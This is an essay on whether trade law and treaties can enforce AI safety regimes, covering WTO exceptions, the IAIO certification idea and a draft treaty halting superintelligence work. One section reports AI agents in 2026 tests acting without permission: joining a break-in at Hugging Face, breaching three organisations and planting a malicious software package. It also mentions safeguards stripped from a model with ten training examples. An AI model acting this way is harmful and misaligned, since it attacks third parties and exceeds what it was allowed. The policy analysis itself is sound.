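Both treaties have exceptions for measures "necessary" to protect life and health. Trager and colleagues list four factors that panels weigh when judging necessity: the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing mass deaths would easily satisfy the first factor. The contribution is harder to prove, since keeping out a hearing aid makes Canadians safer only if the pressure changes X's conduct. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably pass "as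 long as they are effective", but their effectiveness is the main point in doubt.

An alternative is to certify individual developers. Suppose a company in X trains a model that passes every test the IAIO requires. Under the proposal, certified countries would still exclude it because X's regulator is inadequate. The WTO's Appellate Body criticised the American shrimp ban for a similar exclusion. The scheme would be easier to defend if a developer could ask the IAIO to monitor it directly, even when its government had not joined. As drafted, only the government can request this monitoring.

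The public morals exception gives governments more freedom to choose their aims. Shang and Du cite a dispute over the European Union's ban on seal products, in which the panel asked whether the moral concern existed in European society and whether it counted as moral by Europe's own values. They conclude that the exception could cover sanctions against AI that violates fundamental rights or threatens national security, if the sanctions met the other conditions. The exception fits AI surveillance of an ethnic minority better than a missing safety test. A sincere moral concern is also not enough to win a dispute. The United States defended its clean-energy tax credits solely on public morals grounds, according to ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, and in January 2026 the panel ruled against it.

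Countervailing duties would address subsidies rather than lax regulation. Shang and Du argue that a government subsidizes its AI firms if it supplies them with data, such as medical records, that they could not obtain on the market. An importing country could then put a duty on robots or vehicles that benefited, if it also showed that the subsidy was specific to certain firms or industries and injured its own producers. A government that merely leaves its developers unregulated has supplied nothing, so a duty against weak AI law would face the same obstacle as one against weak environmental law.

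### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms or military supplies, or be taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". Unlike Article XX, it has no opening clause against arbitrary discrimination.

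The United States has long argued that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) reports that every WTO panel to consider this view had rejected it by late 2023. The first case, decided in 2019, concerned Ukraine's complaint that Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods. The panel held that a member may largely define its own security interests if it acts in good faith, but that the panel must determine whether an emergency exists. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they affect defence, military or public order interests. Russia met the test, partly because the United Nations General Assembly had recognised the conflict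 and other countries had imposed sanctions over it.

One later panel found that Article XXI did not justify American steel and aluminium duties. Another accepted that the United States had imposed the duties for security reasons and therefore did not treat them as ordinary emergency protection for an industry, according to Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkeys Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023). Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, criticise panels for paying much more attention to when a government may act than to what it may do.

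Shang and Du believe that sanctions over AI can satisfy the exception if the situation is serious enough. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* calls the exception "extremely limited". The 2019 test supports the more cautious view when the measure is a general import ban. A country with no AI regulator may be dangerous, but its neglect alone is not a crisis between states, and a certifying country would have to show an emergency involving every uncertified one. The case for using the exception would be much stronger after a major attack with an uncertified model.

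Controls on chip exports could also be justified under Article XXI's exception for goods that supply a military establishment, even indirectly. This exception does not require an emergency, but its application to goods with both civilian and military uses is still unsettled, as Svetlicinii and Su explain in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*. It could plausibly cover advanced chips but not hearing aids.

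*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes a US proposal for a binding interpretation under which panels would only note that a member had invoked the security exception. That would protect an AI import ban from legal challenge, but also any other import ban, including one unrelated to safety.

### International standards as a defence

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade governs mandatory requirements for goods. It forbids unjustified discrimination and unnecessary obstacles to trade. According to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024), a requirement is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle if it serves a listed aim, such as human safety, and follows a relevant international standard. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to supply such standards.

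This defence is promising but has two weaknesses. First, a body that sets international standards should be open to all WTO members, so a small group of allied countries would have to let others join. Second, the IAIO's rules might not count as standards. When Australia defended its plain packaging for cigarettes by citing guidelines under a World Health Organization treaty, a WTO panel found that the guidelines were not a "standard", partly because they did not set out product requirements for common and repeated use. IAIO rules on how a government should license developers might fail for the same reason, since they would not set requirements for a product such as a hearing aid. Even if the presumption applied, the ban would still be subject to the separate duty not to discriminate.

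The European Union's AI Act follows the agreement more closely because it regulates AI systems sold in the EU, wherever they come from. After the EU notified the WTO of the draft in 2021, China objected that the definition of AI was too broad and that inspectors could demand source code. The EU answered that its definition built on an internationally recognised one, and that officials could see the code only after a reasoned request. The two sides could discuss these objections without having to judge each other's whole system of regulation.

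### Would certification make AI safer?

Trager and colleagues cite encouraging results from other industries. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded the aviation agency, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Much of that improvement presumably came from better aircraft. They also report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

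The exclusion of military AI is a more serious gap, because a government could move a risky project into a military programme and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues reply that arms control is slow, that private firms do most frontier development, and that experience with civilian rules would help governments regulate military systems later. These are good reasons to begin with civilian AI, but governments could still avoid the rules by moving projects into military programmes.

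Chips are easier to control than the products of AI, because they are physical and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Export controls could therefore slow an uncertified country's attempts to train a frontier model without stopping it from using one it had copied.

A common minimum standard may also be hard to write. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions, most of them on matters such as manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where older laws already forbade the conduct. Bans based on an AI system's capabilities are closer to what a frontier standard would need, but only a handful of jurisdictions had them. Some countries ban a practice that others allow on conditions, so one treaty text would not fit both kinds of law neatly.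 Trager and colleagues partly anticipate this by letting governments choose how to implement the standards.

### Proposals and agreements since 2023

International agreements on AI have so far been much weaker than the IAIO scheme. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024, and ten parties had signed it by that September, according to da Fonseca Azevedo, but it is not a trade agreement. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, counted only 18 trade agreements with provisions on AI, and most of those provisions were promises to try to cooperate. They reported in December 2025 that AI still had no global enforcement mechanism.

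Kushe and Mugdha think a global AI treaty is unlikely because the United States, the EU and China regulate from such different premises. They propose building binding rules one trade agreement at a time, including duties to report safety incidents that might cross borders. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to have to choose between differing rules that divide markets and gaps that companies can exploit. He thinks this may push countries with similar interests to form clubs, but that the high stakes could also lead them to isolate themselves. Trager and colleagues had considered a club as an alternative or a first step. Its members could start sooner and would trust one another with more information, but outsiders would have less reason to accept its standards as legitimate.

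Other researchers focus on AI chips instead of goods made with AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines how mechanisms in the hardware could help domestic regulators or an international inspectorate check compliance. It cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would have to let inspectors check the chips, but the inspectors would not need to know which model helped to design a product such as a hearing aid.

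## Whether the reciprocity conditions apply to AI safety regimes

The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would let countries with adequate regulators keep building frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop all of them. It would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one too soon could lead to human extinction. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign. The draft is still a good test of the four reciprocity conditions, because it specifies who may punish whom and when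 the punishment must stop.

### What the draft would ban

The main limits apply to the total computation that a developer uses to train a new model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10^24 | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

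A developer could keep running a model it had trained before the agreement, even one above the limit, but could add no more than 10^23 operations of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10^24 operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that other proposals set their thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations.

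Each country would have 120 days to bring every large set of AI chips into registered, monitored data centres. "Large" means more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A start-up with 100 H100s would have to register, because it would reach 10^22 in little more than a day and 10^24, where the ban begins, in about four months.

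The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient or AI chips faster. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 4 × 10^21 in five years, and 16 unregistered chips could train it in three days.

Inspectors would check compliance by watching data centres with cameras, measuring their power use and interviewing researchers. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence agencies, since neither would trust the other's assurances.

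### Pressure on states outside the agreement

A state that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, although its companies could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad. If there was credible evidence that the state was working towards superintelligence, members could restrict its trade and refuse visas to its citizens. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and launching military strikes on AI hardware. Members could do the same to a member that cheated.

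A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

These measures go far beyond any sanction in the seven earlier cases. A government might defend the chip ban under trade law's security exception, but a military strike needs a different justification. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but lawyers have long disputed whether it covers a strike made before any attack.

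### Harm abroad or ordinary competition?

Sanctions this severe would be hard to justify if lax AI rules only gave foreign companies a price advantage. The best recent evidence that lax rules could do more harm than that comes from tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* recounts that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

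In OpenAI's case, nearly 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic's models breached three organisations, and a malicious package that one model placed in a public software library ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anyone in the world can download from such a library, so a national border would not have protected the victims.

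The incidents are weaker evidence for sanctions against lax countries, because they happened in tests run by leading American developers and a British government institute that exists to make AI safer. A country can take the danger seriously and still harm others by accident, and a sanction aimed at weak law would not address that kind of harm.

Many people also regard differences in AI rules as ordinary regulatory competition. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). On this view, a government that asks less of its developers is choosing faster growth over caution, and other governments are free to choose differently. This is a good defence of most differences in AI rules. If a country does not make companies label generated images, for example,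 its own residents bear most of the consequences.

Supporters of this view can add that the worst dangers are still uncertain. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers at Chinese institutions wrote with international contributors, ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood, but still recommends caution about superintelligence until developers have shown that it is safe and controllable.

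Outsiders may also suspect that safety is a cover for protecting an industry. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that governments can use AI rules and export controls to hold back foreign competitors. She suggests that American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital may be an example. Countries affected by a chip ban under the draft would see it as similar to those limits, even though American and Chinese companies would also have to stop training larger models.

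Regulatory competition does not justify lax standards for a system that could attack computers abroad or escape human control, because a country that trains one puts people at risk who have no say in its laws and no share in the profits. How soon anyone could build such a system is a separate dispute, and the answer affects how severe a sanction can reasonably be.

### Few countries can build frontier AI

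Any legislature can leave AI unregulated, so the condition of equal availability is formally met, but few countries could use that freedom to build a frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. Public cloud companies offer such chips in only 30 countries.

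Money is another barrier. Saudi Arabia announced in 2024 that it would invest $40 billion in AI developers, and the European Union announced plans in 2025 for €200 billion of investment. Aaronson notes that most countries cannot match such sums.

Open-weight models add many countries to the group, but mainly as users of AI. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, and Gomes explains that countries without specialised chips can run smaller versions on ordinary servers and adapt them. People can also remove the safeguards. Researchers did this to one of OpenAI's commercial models with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, and the method also worked on a downloadable model. Misuse of an advanced model could therefore happen in almost any country, even though only a few could create one.

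A ban on frontier training would forbid something most countries could not have done anyway, which makes it easy to accept at first. But it would also preserve the present order. American and Chinese companies could keep running their old models, while a country that acquired enough chips ten years later could never train its own equivalent. Developing countries have a similar complaint about farm subsidies. Free access to existing open models would reduce the inequality, as would a promise to share the benefits of the monitored data centres, which Scher and colleagues suggest as a reason for countries to join.

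### The sanctioning states' own rules

The United States and China would lead the coalition, but neither now complies with the limits in the draft. Developers in both countries have trained models using more than 10^24 operations, so if either government punished another country today for allowing such training, it would fail the condition that a state must itself follow the rules it enforces.

Little in American federal policy would restrain them. The World Internet Conference lists memoranda on how federal agencies should govern AI and an initiative to develop standards for agents, but neither limits what a private company may train. California goes further with a law on catastrophic risk and serious safety incidents, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium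 on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

China has more binding national rules, which cover generative AI services, the labelling of generated content and services that imitate human interaction. These rules mostly govern what companies offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could follow all of them and still train a model that the draft would ban.

The European Union is the strictest of the large powers. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It places extra duties on developers whose models pose systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it does not ban these models. Elsewhere the law is much weaker. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, using data to 30 July 2026. Only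 22 percent of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Few governments could therefore join sanctions over AI safety without exposing their own gaps.

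If the United States and China signed the draft, both would accept the same training limits as everyone else and admit each other's inspectors. FATF also evaluates its leading members, but the United States could abandon company ownership reports and still evaluate other countries. Under the draft, an American company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need a Chinese inspector's signature. This would require much stronger compliance from the leading powers than FATF does, as long as the rules for handling suspected breaches work equally well against both.

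### A council of two

The draft gives most decisions to an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. It can amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, who may only make recommendations.

The draft agreement fails the condition of like treatment because council members can veto action against themselves. Suppose there is credible evidence of secret training at one data centre in Brazil and another in China. Inspecting either site requires the council's consensus. If the United States and China agree to inspect the Brazilian site, Brazil must open it within 24 hours. But China can block an inspection of its own site by voting no, and the United States could do the same for a site in Texas. A finding that a country has broken the agreement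 also requires consensus, and the draft has no rule removing an accused member's vote.

The United States would still have a remedy against China, because any party may take Protective Actions before the council reviews them. Brazil would have the same legal remedy, but it could hardly disable a Chinese or American data centre by force. Brazil had similar difficulty using its aircraft award against Canada, though here the inequality is military as well as commercial.

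Other provisions favour powerful states. Inspections of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could be less intrusive. Scher and colleagues recognise that this might damage the agreement if other countries thought it unfair.

The best defence of the council is practical. An agreement without the two countries that hold about nine-tenths of the computing power would achieve little, and neither is likely to accept a verdict from the other's allies. A small council can also change the limits quickly if training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states might join later. But under the consensus rule, each new member could also block an inspection of itself, so a larger council would have more members that nobody could judge.

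Counting operations at least gives every country the same measurable limit. The officials who applied the American shrimp ban had to decide whether a foreign programme was as effective as their own, which leaves far more room for favouritism. Scholefield and colleagues propose sharing such judgements among a network of national AI safety institutes, which would audit models above a threshold and could pause their development. This would spread power more widely, but the institutes would have to rely on tests of what a model can do. The UK's institute has said that these tests cannot certify a system as safe, so two honest institutes could reach different verdicts on the same model.

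### Lifting sanctions when the harm cannot be undone

The draft meets the condition of release well as long as nobody has built a dangerous model. A country can end the chip ban against it by joining. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish the conditions for ending it as soon as security allows. The state must end the action when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, or when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the relevant chips.

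Suppose that country X secretly trains a dangerous model, admits it and deletes the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that other countries might have no way to verify that X had deleted every copy. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. Destroying X's large data centres would therefore leave much of the danger.

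Other countries could keep their sanctions on X forever, but then X would gain nothing by cooperating, and the next offender would have no reason to confess. They would do better to lift the sanctions once X had accepted lasting inspections, including of small chip clusters that could run the model. The danger would remain, but X would have a reason to help contain it. The aircraft cases raised a milder form of the same problem once Bombardier had delivered its jets.

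Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is reversible, so a sanction for it can end as soon as the government admits them. Training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is among the five he considers almost impossible to reverse.

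If harm is permanent, governments have good reason to act before it happens. The draft allows Protective Actions against a state that "imminently intends" to start forbidden work, as well as one that has already started. But a country can prove it has closed a data centre much more easily than it can prove it has no secret plan, so a sanction based on intentions is the hardest for an innocent country to end.

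The halt has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits, so either could keep every other country under the halt.

### If a rival defects

What a country may do when a rival breaks the agreement depends on which of Fitzmaurice's three kinds of obligation it has accepted.

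| Kind of obligation | Argument for treating AI safety this way | What a rival's breach would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Each power gives up an advantage in exchange for the other doing so | A matching response against the rival alone |
| Interdependent | One country's restraint achieves little if others carry on | Suspension of the whole agreement after a serious enough breach |
| Integral | A dangerous system threatens everyone, whoever builds it | Pressure on the rival, but no right to copy it |

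Some duties in the draft look reciprocal. If China shut out American inspectors, the United States could shut out Chinese ones without much direct harm to other countries. The limits on training do not look reciprocal, because if the United States answered a forbidden Chinese training run with one of its own, it would add to the danger for Brazil, which had broken no rule.

The catch-up estimates of Scher and colleagues support treating the training limits as interdependent. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A country that stopped alone would therefore give up its lead and delay the danger only briefly. The draft's withdrawal clause follows the same logic by letting a party leave,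 as some arms control treaties do, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

The case for an integral duty rests on the same authors' view of the risk. If superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, a country would gain nothing by building it first. The draft largely adopts this position, since its remedy for a breach is to stop the offender. Even a country that withdrew because its rival had cheated would have to surrender its large chip clusters, so it could not lawfully resume the race.

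Governments that are less certain of disaster may disagree. Suppose a rival has resumed work on superintelligence and cannot be stopped. A government values winning the race at 100, living under the rival's dominance at 50 and extinction at 0. If it maintains its own halt, the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, so the expected score is 45. If it joins the race, it has an even chance of winning, so the expected score is 75 if humanity survives. Joining therefore looks better unless the added haste raises the risk of extinction above 40 percent.

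That result depends heavily on how bad the government thinks the rival's dominance would be. If the government scores it at 90, because it values survival far more than power, joining looks better only if the risk is below about 15 percent. If extinction is certain in either case, racing gains nothing. Two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether a breach by one should release the other.

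The example also assumes that nobody can stop the rival, whereas the draft relies on stopping it. Stopping a small country that depends on imported chips is plausible, but stopping the United States or China is much less so, since both have nuclear weapons and their own chip industries. The duty not to copy an offender is therefore hardest to sustain when the offender is one of the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

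A treaty can treat its duties differently. Inspection rights could be reciprocal, so that each power could suspend them in response to obstruction. The limits on training could be interdependent, although a training run 1 percent over the limit should not end the halt. Duties to report dangerous incidents and protect whistleblowers make more sense as integral, because a government should warn other countries even if a rival does not.

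### Deregulating to win

Some politicians and companies conclude from the fear of a rival that a country should cut its own safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it would fail even if national security were the only aim. He says its supporters assume that a lead in AI will last, that safety rules slow developers down significantly, and that winning the race makes a country safer.

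Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing a measured gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. These figures come from a 2025 report, so they are a poor guide to the gap in late 2026, but they show how quickly a lead can shrink. A supporter of racing could reply that even a short lead might be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly. But rapid self-improvement would make speed more dangerous as well as more valuable, because people would have less time to notice that they were losing control.

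Abiri argues that clear standards can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found its effects on competitiveness were generally small. AI safety tests might cost more or less than pollution filters, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

His argument is strongest on whether deregulation makes a country safer. A country that stops screening orders for synthetic DNA, or stops checking whether its AI models can help design a virus, puts its own people at risk first. It would be worse off even if its rival had already stopped, so the rival's laxity is no reason to follow. But this reasoning supports only rules that protect a country even when it acts alone. A government that accepted it could keep testing dangerous models after a rival had stopped, and still find it unacceptable to halt frontier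 training alone for decades.
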